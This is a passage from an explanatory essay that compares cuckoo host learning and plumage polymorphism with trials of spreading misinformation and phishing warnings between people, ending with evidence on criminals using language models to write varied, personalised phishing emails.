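Parasitic jaegers are a closer parallel to cuckoos. These seabirds, which come in light and dark forms, chase puffins and make them drop their fish. A robbed puffin survives to learn from the experience. *Apostatic Selection and Kleptoparasitism in the Parasitic Jaeger* (Arnason, 1978) reports observations from southern Iceland, where about 10 per cent of jaegers were light. Light birds hunting alone succeeded in 25 of 31 chases (81 per cent), compared with 441 of 704 (63 per cent) for dark ones. An average puffin met a jaeger about twice a week and lost its fish about once a week, so it had plenty of chances to learn.

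If the two forms are otherwise equal, this gap implies a *k*(1 − *g*) of about 0.22. A completely new form would then succeed 22 percentage points more often than a form that made up the whole population. But the sample may have included as few as three light birds, and they may simply have been skilful. Light plumage might also be better for robbing puffins however common it is. Arnason asked for data from places where dark jaegers are rare, since only the rarity explanation predicts that dark birds would do better there.

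Prey do not always treat a rare attacker differently. For *Antagonistic effects of predator color morph abundance and saliency* (2025), Matchette, Schneider and colleagues counted trumpetfish, which are long, thin predators of small reef fish, around Curaçao. Yellow trumpetfish were much rarer than brown or blue ones. They then pulled a model of each colour past 48 colonies of damselfish. The damselfish noticed and fled from all three at similar distances, and if anything reacted slightly more to the rare yellow one.

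Damselfish may recognise trumpetfish by their outline, in which case *g* is close to 1 and colour is irrelevant. Matchette and colleagues also suggest that yellow trumpetfish are easier to see, and that this cancels out the benefit of being rare. The model is consistent with both explanations, because hosts treat the morphs equally at the balance point even if rarity matters. The films of cuckoos at Czech nests are ambiguous for the same reason. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to change how often damselfish meet each colour and see whether their responses change.

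### More than two forms

If *n* forms are equally common and have the same baseline *b*, hosts mob each form with probability *b* + *k*(1/*n* + *g*(1 − 1/*n*)). The table uses *b* = 0.3 and *k* = 0.5.

| Number of forms | No generalisation (*g* = 0) | Partial generalisation (*g* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.675 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.575 |
| Unlimited | 0.30 | 0.55 |

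When a parasite has many forms, hosts lose the benefit of learning that is specific to one form but keep the benefit of learning that applies across forms. If hosts do not generalise at all, ten forms bring mobbing nearly back to its baseline. Hosts that generalise partially keep at least half the benefit of learning, however many forms the parasite has.

The second form also provides half of the total protection from mobbing that variety can give, and each later form adds less. When *n* forms are already present, hosts mob a new one less than the others by *k*(1 − *g*)/*n*. With *k* at 0.5 and no generalisation (*g* = 0), the new form's advantage is 50 percentage points when there is one existing form, but only 5 when there are ten. A new colour with even a small drawback will therefore fail once there are several others, which may be one reason why common cuckoos have only two kinds of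 female.

Simulations of prey suggest the same conclusion. Franks and Oxford (2009), in *The Evolution of Exuberant Visible Polymorphisms*, started with 200 identical prey that could mutate into any of 15 forms. Each of 20 predators got better at finding the forms it ate and worse at finding the rest. Even when this effect was strong, only a few forms persisted. Many more persisted, sometimes nearly all 15, when the predators also avoided the first individual they met of any unfamiliar form.

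Wariness of strange animals protects new forms of prey, because wary predators leave them alone, but it should harm new forms of a parasite, because wary hosts may attack them. In the model, this gives new forms a higher baseline risk of attack, which could cancel the benefit of being new. Reed warblers do not seem to be this wary, since they rarely mob the wooden parrot.

Franks and Oxford confirmed Merilaita's earlier finding that apostatic selection alone does not keep two forms in a small population indefinitely, because one eventually dies out by chance. When they allowed occasional mutations, which could also represent immigrants, both forms lasted for all 500,000 steps of the simulation. Merilaita had also found that apostatic selection weakens as the number of predators grows. Social learning among hosts might partly prevent this, because all the hosts in a stretch of reedbed would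 be alert to the same morph.

### The speed of a warning

The model so far ignores time. A new form is safest when it first appears, before any warning about it has spread. Suppose a share *a* of hosts is alert to it at the start, and the alert share then grows logistically at rate *r*. It grows slowly while few hosts can raise the alarm, then quickly, then slowly again when few are left to warn. If the parasite abandons the form after *L* days, the average share of hosts alert to it during that time is

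ln(1 − *a* + *a* exp(*rL*))/(*rL*).

If 1 per cent of hosts are alert at the start and the rate is 1 per day, the average share of hosts alert is about 2 per cent for a form used for one day, 18 per cent for five days and 54 per cent for ten. For a given starting share, the average depends only on the rate multiplied by the number of days, so hosts that pass on warnings twice as fast gain nothing if the parasite changes its appearance twice as often.

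Generalisation is especially valuable here because it gives hosts a head start. After five days, 60 per cent of hosts are alert to the first form. If a fifth of them also recognise the next form, 12 per cent are alert to it from the beginning, and the average share alert over its five days is 59 per cent instead of 18. Carry-over that looks negligible in a single test could therefore help hosts greatly against a parasite that keeps changing.

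A female cuckoo can't change colour from week to week, so this calculation applies better to deceivers who can, such as people who send fraudulent messages. But the speed at which warnings spread also affects a rare cuckoo, because neighbours can only spread a warning about her morph when one of its females appears. Suppose grey females make nine visits in ten, so that warnings spread at 0.9 per day for grey and 0.1 for rufous. Over the first ten days, an average of 49 per cent of hosts are alert to grey females and 2 per cent to rufous ones. Grey females are nine times as common but face nearly 30 times as many alert hosts. Over 100 days the gap narrows to 95 per cent against 54, so the rare morph gains most from social learning early on. Many hosts die between summers, which would repeatedly return the population to this early stage.

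Nobody has measured how fast warnings about cuckoos spread through a reedbed, but a study of wild tits measured how fast they learned to avoid bitter food. *Social transmission in the wild can reduce predation pressure on novel prey* (2021), by Hämäläinen, Hoppitt and colleagues, describes feeders in a wood near Cambridge that offered almonds in two colours, one of them bitter. Electronic tags recorded which of 191 blue tits and great tits came to each feeder. Visits to the bitter colour took seven days to fall below 10 per cent of the total. In two further tests with new pairs of colours, this took eight days each time.

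Learning about one bitter colour did not noticeably speed up learning about the next. This does not rule out generalisation between similar colours, because Hämäläinen and colleagues had deliberately chosen very different ones and untrained young birds kept arriving. The tits learned partly from each other. A bird was less likely to choose the bitter colour if the birds it usually fed with had already tried it. The researchers inferred what each bird had probably seen from the feeder records. A rate of 1 per day is therefore not absurd for small birds, at least when they can sample the food many times a day, but warblers see cuckoos far less often.

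### When recognition helps the one recognised

Social learning doesn't always favour rare forms. Thorogood, Kokko and Mappes (2018), in *Social transmission of avoidance among predators facilitates the spread of novel prey*, studied prey that taste bad and advertise it with conspicuous colours. Such prey benefit when predators recognise them, but the first to appear are easy to see and no predator has yet learned to avoid them.

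The researchers showed 15 great tits a video of another tit opening a paper packet marked with a square, tasting the bitter almond inside and vigorously wiping its beak. Another 15 saw the packets but no bird. Each tit then searched a room and could eat 12 packets. The room held 24 bitter packets marked with squares and 24 edible ones marked with crosses, and the edible ones were hard to see because the floor was also printed with crosses. Watching one bad experience reduced the risk to the square packets by 32 per cent, and the birds that had seen it were still eating fewer of them two days later.

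Thorogood and colleagues modelled this effect mathematically, with predators that learn by tasting prey or by watching others do so. In one case, a fifth of the prey had warning colours at the start. These colours spread to the whole population if the predators learned from each other, and died out if they did not. Recognition protects bad-tasting prey, so each gains from looking like the rest. Social learning should instead make cuckoos more varied, because recognition exposes a cuckoo and she gains from looking different.

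Work on warning colours also suggests that the cuckoo model is too simple at low frequencies. Thompson and Portugal (2025) cite studies in which predators start to lose their learned avoidance of warning-coloured prey when they meet it too rarely. If hosts likewise forget a morph they hardly ever see, learning would disappear below some threshold instead of falling in proportion to the morph's share. Females of a very rare morph would then be safer than the model implies, which would make it even harder to explain why they don't spread in Britain.

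### Copying advice that has gone out of date

Learning from others can also fail because the world has changed since they learned. Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, explored this with an imaginary species, the "snerdwump", whose environment has two possible states, each requiring a different behaviour. Some snerdwumps find out the current state for themselves, at some loss of fitness, while others copy a random member of the previous generation.

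Copying works well while it is rare, because most of the animals available to copy have checked the environment recently. As copiers become common, they increasingly copy each other, and their information gets older. Natural selection increases copying until copiers do no better than animals that learn alone. At that point the average animal is no better off than if none copied, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

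Let *C* be what an individual loses by finding out for itself, as a fraction of what it gains by behaving correctly, and let *u* be the chance in each generation that something disturbs the environment, after which either state is equally likely. If copying involves no loss, the share of copiers settles at (*C* − *u*)/(*C*(1 − *u*)). When *C* is one half, 89 per cent of the population copies if *u* is 0.1, 33 per cent if *u* is 0.4, and none once *u* reaches 0.5. Under this model, a parasite that changed its appearance often enough would make the previous generation's warnings useless.

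Reed warblers are less exposed to this problem than snerdwumps. They copy neighbours that are mobbing a cuckoo at that moment, and they can see the cuckoo for themselves, so their information is current. It would be out of date if they kept mobbing only grey females once most local females were rufous. The problem should be worse for warnings that pass between individuals without anyone seeing the danger again.

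Critical social learning, a more careful kind of copying, avoids the paradox. The learner copies first, then works the problem out alone if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) found that this strategy always does better than pure copying and usually better than pure individual learning. Individual learning can do better if the environment is extremely variable, if copying is very inaccurate, or if copying demands much more of the learner than learning alone does.

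The strategy depends on the learner finding out when the copied behaviour has failed. Tits find out at once. When Hämäläinen and colleagues made the bitter blue almonds edible, birds began returning to them on the first day, partly by following adults that had already gone back, and within nine days they were visiting both colours equally. A warbler that fails to mob an unfamiliar cuckoo gets no such signal and may never connect the loss of its brood with the bird it ignored, so it has little reason to correct what it learned from its neighbours.

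### The price of a broad rule

Generalisation protects hosts against both rare and changing cuckoo forms, but the main drawback of generalising as widely as possible is false alarms. A rule broad enough to cover every cuckoo will also cover some harmless birds and some dangerous ones.

Suppose that of every 100 unfamiliar birds that come near a nest, one is a rufous female cuckoo, five are sparrowhawks and 94 are harmless. If the hosts adopt a broader rule for which birds to mob, the chance of mobbing rises by 40 percentage points for the cuckoo, 5 for each hawk and 10 for each harmless bird. About 4 per cent of the extra mobbing will be aimed at a cuckoo. If the hosts gain 1 unit by mobbing a cuckoo, lose 9 by mobbing a hawk and lose 0.01 by mobbing a harmless bird, then for every 100 birds the broader rule brings them a gain of 0.4 units and a loss of about 2.3. Nearly all of the loss comes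 from mobbing hawks. With these values, the hosts should leave the rufous cuckoo alone.

The same rule gains 4 units, and so becomes worthwhile, if ten of the 100 birds are rufous cuckoos instead of one, with correspondingly fewer harmless birds. It is also worthwhile at the original frequency if there are no hawks. Even if hosts can generalise, a rare morph may therefore escape because it is too uncommon to justify the mistakes that guarding against it would cause. This would strengthen the morph's advantage while it is rare and remove that advantage as it spreads.

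Large, aggressive hosts seem to tolerate many false alarms, such as the great reed warblers' attacks on doves in the trials by Trnka and Grim. Mistakes probably do these birds little harm, at least where there are no sparrowhawks. For smaller hosts, alarm calls may also attract predators or another cuckoo.

Copying can multiply the harm from false alarms. *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of a jumpy wildebeest that sets off a stampede. If each false alarm at a reed warbler nest draws in the pairs on both sides, three pairs leave their eggs instead of one. The Wicken warblers that watched neighbours mob a parrot did not start mobbing parrots themselves, which limits the damage. A less selective host would gain protection against unfamiliar cuckoos but would also copy its neighbours' mistakes.

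Frequent false alarms might also make hosts ignore real ones. The tits stopped avoiding blue almonds within nine days of no longer needing to, and warblers might similarly stop responding to neighbours that are usually wrong. In the model of speed, this would lower *r* for every form, including the common one.

Hosts could generalise more safely from a feature that all cuckoos share and hawks lack. Colour and outline are poor candidates because the grey cuckoo resembles a hawk in both. Behaviour is more promising, since a female cuckoo of any colour has to lay in the host's nest and a sparrowhawk does not. But by the time a warbler has seen her lay, its only remaining defence is to reject the egg, at the risk of throwing out one of its own.

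## Trials of whether warnings passed between people protect against new forms of deception

In the models, a warning fails if it spreads too slowly or if those who receive it do not recognise the next disguise. Researchers can look for both problems in people by testing whether someone who has learned to spot a deception makes others better at spotting it, and whether any of them can spot a form that nobody warned them about. The relevant trials concern misinformation and phishing (fraudulent messages that seek access or money).

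Most of these trials train each person directly, so they can't show whether a warning spreads. Two of the trials below tested whether untrained people improved. One used written messages between strangers in the United States, and the other studied the parents of schoolchildren in India. A third tested whether reports from employees could quickly expose an attack on their company.

### Talking after an inoculation

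Inoculation means warning people with a weakened example of a manipulative technique so that they recognise the technique later. The name comes from vaccination, and some researchers hope that inoculated people will also protect those who aren't, as in herd immunity. Compton and Pfau argued in 2009 that the effect would probably spread by word of mouth, partly because inoculation makes people feel their views are threatened.

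People seem to talk more after an inoculation. *The General Content of Postinoculation Talk* (2015) reports that inoculated people more often passed on what they had learned and argued for it, and that the people they talked to more often challenged them. Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022), in *Postinoculation talk on social media*, analysed 36,127 comments by Reddit users who had joined a discussion of *Bad News*, a game in which the player builds a fake news empire. These users later argued against misinformation more than a comparison group did, but the difference was tiny, about 0.035 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals vary). The users had also chosen to join the discussion, so they may already have been more argumentative. Neither study measured whether the listeners became harder to deceive.

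### Second-hand warnings

Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022), in *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*, tested the people who received the warnings. They recruited 8,525 Americans, of whom 3,805 met all the conditions for inclusion. Some played *Bad Vaxx*, a 15-minute game about four techniques common in vaccine misinformation: emotional storytelling, fake expertise, appeals to what is natural, and conspiracy theories. The players then wrote a short message meant to protect someone who had not played.

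Ten days later, people who had only played Tetris each read one of the players' messages and wrote their own. After another ten days, another group who had only played Tetris each read one of these new messages. On one random day within the 30 days, each participant rated how manipulative 12 invented social media posts were. Their score was their average rating for manipulative posts minus their average for neutral ones. The table gives each group's advantage over a control group in standard deviations, and asterisks mark statistically significant results.

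| Group | Days 0–10 | Days 11–20 | Days 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played the game once | 0.76* | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Played again on day 10 | – | 0.43* | 1.13* |
| Read a player's message on day 10 | – | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Read a reader's message on day 20 | – | – | 0.22 |

Reading a message did not significantly help, but the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit. The 95 per cent interval for the effect of players' messages on days 11–20 runs from −0.13 to 0.39. The reported statistics imply that the analyses used far fewer than 3,805 people, perhaps 365 for days 11–20 and 125 for days 21–30. Estimates from such small samples vary widely by chance. For example, the estimated benefit of playing twice more than doubled after day 20, but the true benefit is unlikely to have grown that much.

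In their messages, players often mentioned emotion, conspiracy theories and vaccines, but readers mostly gave general advice, such as checking sources. The techniques were largely missing after one retelling.

Taken at face value, the estimates imply that receiving a player's message gives about 17 per cent of the benefit of playing the game (0.13 compared with 0.76 over the first ten days). If every retelling lost the same share of the benefit, each person would have to warn about six others for the protection to keep spreading. Both estimates are very imprecise, so this calculation is only an illustration.

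A reed warbler that answers an alarm sees both the cuckoo and its neighbours' reaction to it, whereas these readers saw only advice, without a deceptive post. Maertens and colleagues suggest testing messages in which people explain what is misleading about a particular post, which would be closer to what the warblers experience. A real conversation might also work better than one message from a stranger. On the other hand, the researchers removed irrelevant messages before anyone read them, which doesn't happen in ordinary life.

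### From pupils to their parents

A much larger field trial, reported in *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar et al.), had a more encouraging result. It involved 13,592 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages in Bihar, India's poorest state. In about half of the villages, chosen at random, pupils could attend four 90-minute classes on judging information, with examples about health. In one exercise, they practised talking to a parent who repeats a falsehood at dinner. Pupils in the other villages could attend English classes instead.

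In the weeks after the classes, pupils in the first group were better at telling true health claims from false ones by 0.32 standard deviations. About four months after the classes, the researchers phoned 2,059 pupils and a parent or guardian of each. The pupils were still ahead by 0.26 standard deviations, and their parents were ahead of the parents of pupils who had studied English by 0.27.

This is the best evidence here that protection can reach people who had no training. Surprisingly, the parents gained about as much as their children had retained. The pupils had brought home printed summaries and homework, so some parents may have read the lessons themselves. That would still be useful, but it would not show that children can pass on a warning in their own words. The researchers found a clear benefit to parents only in judging health claims, and did not test whether the parents went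 on to protect anyone else.

The classes made pupils less inclined to share a friend's misinformation, but they remained hesitant to correct the friend, which Amar et al. attribute to norms against confrontation. Someone who quietly declines to forward a false message avoids spreading it but, unlike a warbler that mobs a cuckoo, doesn't warn others.

### Advice and stories at work

Many employers train staff against phishing by sending them harmless imitation phishing emails and showing a lesson to anyone who clicks the link. This is called embedded training. Wash and Cooper, in *Who Provides Phishing Training?* (2018), tested whether it matters who appears to give the lesson. In late 2016 they sent four imitation emails over six weeks to 1,945 staff at Michigan State University. Those who clicked saw either advice or a story about a phishing incident, presented as coming from a security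 expert or a fellow employee. A control group saw no lesson.

| Lesson | Staff who clicked again |
|---|---|
| Advice from an expert | 14 of 76 (18%) |
| No lesson | 19 of 81 (23%) |
| Story from a fellow employee | 21 of 89 (24%) |
| Advice from a fellow employee | 22 of 87 (25%) |
| Story from an expert | 30 of 88 (34%) |

Wash and Cooper conclude that advice works better from experts and stories work better from peers, but differences this large could easily arise by chance (*P* = 0.2). Even the peer's story worked no better than no lesson. The "peer" was only a line of text on a web page, and people may react differently to a colleague they know.

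The experiment did not measure whether warnings spread among staff. The researchers selected only 2,000 of about 7,500 eligible staff, partly to make participants less likely to talk to each other. The click rate still fell from 11.7 per cent on the first day to 6.4 per cent a week later, although only people who clicked could get a lesson. Some staff may have warned others, but the first emails could also have made people warier without any conversation, and there was no comparison group that had not received them.

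### One report on behalf of everyone

A warning can also protect people who never hear it, because once an employee reports a suspicious email, a security team can block it for the whole company. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested this approach in a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees of one company. The reports exposed new phishing campaigns quickly, the company could handle the workload, and employees kept reporting over long periods. Embedded training did not make employees more resistant and may have made some more susceptible.

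Collective reporting works because only a few people need to recognise the message. Suppose each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of promptly reporting a phishing email, independently of the others. If 500 people receive the same email, the chance that at least one reports it is over 99 per cent. If the attacker instead sends 50 different versions to ten people each, the chance that anyone reports a given version is only about 10 per cent. Variety therefore protects the attacker unless the security team can link the versions, for example through a shared web address.

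The experiment by Lain and colleagues shows that employees can report suspicious messages quickly enough to be useful. The harm these reports prevent in practice will also depend on how fast the security team acts and how much attackers vary their messages.

### New examples, new topics and new techniques

Early inoculations against misinformation prepared people for a particular false claim. Games such as *Bad News* and *Bad Vaxx* instead teach manipulation techniques, in the hope that players will recognise false claims nobody has made yet. In the cuckoo model, a warning about a technique should have a higher *g*, the measure of generalisation, than a warning about a single claim.

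The invented posts in the *Bad Vaxx* test were new to the players, but they used the techniques the game had taught and were also about vaccines. Success on this test is like recognising another grey cuckoo after seeing one, so it doesn't show that a player would recognise a technique the game had left out.

The trial in Bihar also tested whether pupils could apply their training to stories they had not been taught about. The classes had covered only two of the eight health stories in the first test, and leaving those two out did not change the result. The later phone survey included political stories from the 2024 election, although the classes had deliberately avoided politics. Trained pupils judged these better by 0.31 standard deviations, so the benefit was no smaller on an untaught subject. The classes had taught general habits that apply to politics as well as health, such as noticing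 emotional language and asking whether a source has the right expertise. These habits might help less against a deceiver who writes calmly and imitates a reliable source.

Ancina, Zumbrägel and Krämer (2026), in *I Don’t Believe Misinformation, But I Might Share It*, designed a more direct comparison, set in messaging services such as WhatsApp. They compared inoculating participants against the argument they would later see with inoculating them on a different topic. The experiment had only 154 participants. Even if they were split into two equal groups, it would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if that difference were nearly half a standard deviation or more, which is larger than the gains in Bihar.

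### Ten different phishing emails

The largest of these phishing trials also tested whether training helps with unfamiliar messages. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) analysed eight months of imitation phishing emails sent in 2023 to 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to a control group or to one of four kinds of embedded training. It used ten emails and varied their order, so employees almost always received one they had not seen before.

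Training reduced the share of employees who clicked by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email affected that share much more.

| Subject of the email | Clicked, control group (%) | Clicked, training groups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6 | 1.5–2.4 |
| Login account | 3.4 | 1.0–1.3 |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4 | 16.4–20.1 |
| Vacation policy | 31.0 | 29.9–32.0 |

An attacker who switched from the Outlook email to the one about vacation would get about 17 times as many clicks. Training may have failed to generalise to the vacation email, or employees may care more about their vacation than about their password, in which case the email would succeed even if they had seen many like it. The experiment shows that an attacker can gain a lot by trying different messages, but not how much of the gain comes from a message being unfamiliar and how much from it being tempting.

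Two of the training groups received advice about the exact email they had clicked, and the other two received general tips. Neither approach consistently protected employees better against later emails, but the comparison is weak because few people paid attention to either. More than half of the training sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of all sessions.

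Employees who completed an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to click on phishing links in future than those who were shown one but did not finish it. Ho and colleagues think the lesson itself may have helped, because employees who completed a static page did not improve in the same way. If the difference arose only because careful people finish their training, those who completed the static page should also have clicked less. But fewer people finished the interactive lessons, which required them to answer every question, so those who did may have been unusually careful.

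The experiment also did not measure whether employees passed on what they learned. Trained employees could have told untrained colleagues in the same organisation about the lessons, which would have helped the control group and made training look less effective than it was. But employees paid so little attention to the lessons that they may have had little to pass on. Randomising whole departments, as the Bihar trial did with villages, would reduce the spread of lessons to the control group. If some people in each trained department were also left without lessons, the trial could measure how much they learned from their colleagues.

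### A lesson or a reminder

Training might help mostly by reminding people that phishing exists. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a later study by Lain's team, compared training with emails that only warned of consequences for failing future tests. Ho and colleagues report that training helped slightly and that the warning emails worked just as well. Lain's team also interviewed 25 participants and found that training could cause misunderstandings and overconfidence.

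A warning might teach people to recognise one kind of phishing message or only remind them that phishing is a danger. The same question arose with reed warblers, which might learn from an alarm what a cuckoo looks like or only that one is nearby. A reminder should make people warier of every kind of phishing message, including new ones, whereas a lesson about one kind may not. But a reminder doesn't give them a new way to identify a convincing message, and its effect probably fades as they forget the danger.

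*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a more positive result for continuous training. Susceptibility to phishing fell by 52 per cent within six to eight months at an organisation that combined regular imitation emails with immediate feedback. Other causes could explain part of the fall, and the paper acknowledges that its design did not fully remove them. Clicks also varied with holidays, when employees left many emails unread, and with hiring. During hiring periods, new employees were less than a tenth of the workforce but made about a quarter of the clicks, so they were at least three times as likely to click as everyone else. They may have lacked training or not yet known what a normal email from their employer looked like.

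Dawkins and Haney, in *Beyond the Click*, describe the value of imitation phishing as hotly debated. The randomised trials with an untrained control group deserve more weight, because without one, a fall in clicks over time can mean that the later emails were easier to spot.

### How long the protection lasts

In the *Bad Vaxx* experiment, players who did not play again had a significant advantage only in the first ten days. The fall from 0.76 to 0.28 suggests rapid forgetting, but the first figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 1.47, so the speed of forgetting is very uncertain. Earlier research on *Bad News* found that the effect could last at least 13 weeks with periodic reminders. The Bihar pupils still showed a benefit after about four months without reminders, perhaps because they had been offered six hours of teaching rather than a 15-minute game.

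Phishing lessons may fade too. Ho and colleagues cite studies in which people's gains on security tests disappeared within one to five months. At UC San Diego Health, employees who had recently completed their compulsory annual course clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months earlier. This pattern could appear if the course had a lasting effect or if it had never worked.

Forgetting also limits how far warnings spread. If people remember a lesson for only ten days, they have to warn others within that time, and those others have to encounter the deception before they forget too. Booster sessions help attendees and might also give them another occasion to warn others.

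### Better judgement or more suspicion

A person who calls everything false will catch every lie, so counting only the lies people catch cannot show whether their judgement has improved. Many researchers therefore subtract the average rating of true items from that of false ones, as in the *Bad Vaxx* test. Higham argues that researchers who use this measure can still mistake greater suspicion for a better ability to tell true from false.

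When people become readier to call claims false, the gap between how often they do so for false claims and for true ones can widen, even if they are no better at telling the two apart. Suppose people call a claim false when it seems suspicious enough, and at first do so for 31 per cent of false claims and 1 per cent of true ones, a gap of 30 points. If they then need less suspicion to call a claim false, these figures could rise to 69 and 7 per cent, a gap of 62 points, under standard assumptions about how suspicion varies. Signal detection theory avoids mistaking this change for better judgement by estimating people's ability to tell true from false separately from their readiness to say "false".

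Two large analyses using signal detection theory reached opposite conclusions. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, combined 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that games and videos improved people's ability to separate reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. It concludes that inoculation and media literacy training did not improve this ability and only made people more inclined to call information false.

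Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, describes the first analysis as a direct rebuttal of an earlier one of just eight studies. Sander van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, who both helped develop inoculation, worked on the first analysis, so one by a team with no stake in the method would be valuable. The second analysis covers a wider mix of training and does not straightforwardly test the same games and videos. It also found that ability improved after three to four weeks, which is hard to reconcile with rapid forgetting. For now, it is reasonable to think that some inoculations improve judgement, but not to assume that any particular one does.

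The second analysis also found that paying people for correct answers improved their judgement without making them more suspicious. Some people can evidently tell true from false better than they usually do. A warning that makes them more careful might therefore help against new forms of deception, even if it teaches them nothing about those forms.

The harm done by extra suspicion depends on how suspicious people already are. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 194,438 participants in 40 countries and found that people were already better at recognising false news as false than true news as true. In Bihar, by contrast, most pupils believed both true and false health claims. The classes at first made them slightly more doubtful of true claims, but this effect was no longer detectable four months later. But because nearly all the pupils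 believed the true claims to begin with, some of the apparent gain in judgement could still be general suspicion, as in the example above.

Suspicion also does more harm in ordinary life than in an experiment where half the items are false. If 10 of every 1,000 emails are fraudulent, the change in the example would lead people to catch about four more frauds but reject about 60 more genuine emails. The phishing trials at Michigan State and UC San Diego Health could not detect this harm because they recorded how staff responded to imitation phishing, but not how many genuine emails staff ignored.

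## Observed use of AI to vary deceptive messages

The phishing trials used a handful of fixed emails, so an employee who had seen one could have described it to the next person to receive it. Criminals can now use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to write a different message for each recipient for a few cents. If they do, a warning about one message will rarely match the next.

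### How much malicious email AI writes

Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, ran three AI-text detectors over hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that the security company Barracuda Networks had caught. They calibrated the detectors on emails sent before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which people almost certainly wrote. The most precise detector indicated that by April 2025 AI was writing at least 51 per cent of spam and at least 14 per cent of business email compromise attacks. In these attacks, the sender typically poses as a colleague or supplier to get a payment. The sample leaves out emails that got past Barracuda, which may be the better disguised ones.

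The attackers used AI to polish their emails and to write several versions of the same message. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), they also seem to test which wordings get past filters and attract more clicks. But Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to improve their writing, not to change their strategies.

Security companies' estimates of how much phishing is AI-generated vary widely. Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds* (2026) reports that AI generated under 5 per cent of the phishing that Hoxhunt observed for most of 2025, before a 14-fold rise late in the year. Kaseya cited industry research that put the figure at 83 per cent, according to IT Pro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year*. These companies sell protection against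 phishing, see different emails and may not mean the same thing by "AI-generated", so the calibrated sample deserves more weight.

Victims report AI much less often. The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025, and 22,364 of them (about 2 per cent) mentioned AI, according to PPC Land. The complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million of nearly $21 billion in losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the bureau thinks its AI figures may be too low. That is likely, since victims often can't tell whether AI wrote a message.

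### Tailoring a message to its target

Rewording an email makes it harder to match against a warning, and tailoring it to the recipient also makes it more tempting. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of tailoring during a university's phishing awareness training with about 7,700 recipients. The click rate was 3.9 per cent for generic emails, 10.0 per cent for emails tailored by AI, and 24.2 per cent for emails tailored by people.

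The AI emails were less persuasive than the hand-tailored ones but cost only about 3 cents each. At these rates, 1,000 AI emails would cost $30 and get 100 clicks. Getting as many clicks would take about 410 hand-tailored emails, which would have to cost about 7 cents each to match that price.

AI did better in other experiments. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), AI and human experts each got 54 per cent of recipients to click, compared with 12 per cent for a control email. With only about 25 people per group, the true rates for AI and experts could easily differ by 20 points. KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reports that people fell for AI-written scams more often than human-written ones. The results probably depend on which models and human writers the researchers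 compared. Czybik and colleagues used models they could run on their own computers, so stronger ones might have done better.

Real phishing seems to have lagged behind what these experiments show is possible. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written test emails with 6,000 real phishing emails. AI judges classed about two-thirds of the real ones as aimed at particular targets, but these scored only 8.6 per cent for personalisation, against 75 to 92 per cent for the test emails.

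Deceivers also copy voices and faces. *Deepfakes attacks on the rise* (Page, 2026) cites a Gartner survey in which 41 per cent of corporate security chiefs reported at least one incident involving a deepfake (an AI imitation of a real person) in the previous 12 months. A security specialist told Page that attackers use cloned voices more often than fake video, and tend to save fake video for valuable targets. The figure doesn't show how many attempts each company faced or how many succeeded.

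Unlike a reworded email, a cloned voice succeeds by resembling a particular person the target trusts, so it is more like a cuckoo egg that matches the host's eggs than like a rare plumage colour.

### How quickly the forms change

Apostol (2026), in *AI-Powered Phishing Accelerated to One Attack Every 19 Seconds in 2025*, reports one set of industry figures for 2025 in which 76 per cent of the web links that began an infection and 82 per cent of malicious files were unique. Help Net Security's *AI is driving a new kind of phishing at scale* (2026) explains that blocklists are less useful when security teams rarely see the same link or file twice.

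These figures count links and files, not wordings, and simple software could produce unique links long before language models existed. They also don't show how long attackers keep using each form of a message, which matters as much as how fast warnings spread. A warning about a form sent to only one target can't protect anyone else, however fast it spreads, unless it helps people recognise other forms.

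Attackers can also switch channels. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) records a 40 per cent rise in text-message phishing from the first quarter of 2026 to the second. Switching channels need not involve AI, but it could make a warning less effective if people have learned to apply it only to email.

### What happened to "delve"

For a long time, security advice was to look for spelling mistakes and bad grammar. AI removes those mistakes, and people have started looking for signs of AI instead, such as the word "delve" and the em dash, which most keyboards lack.

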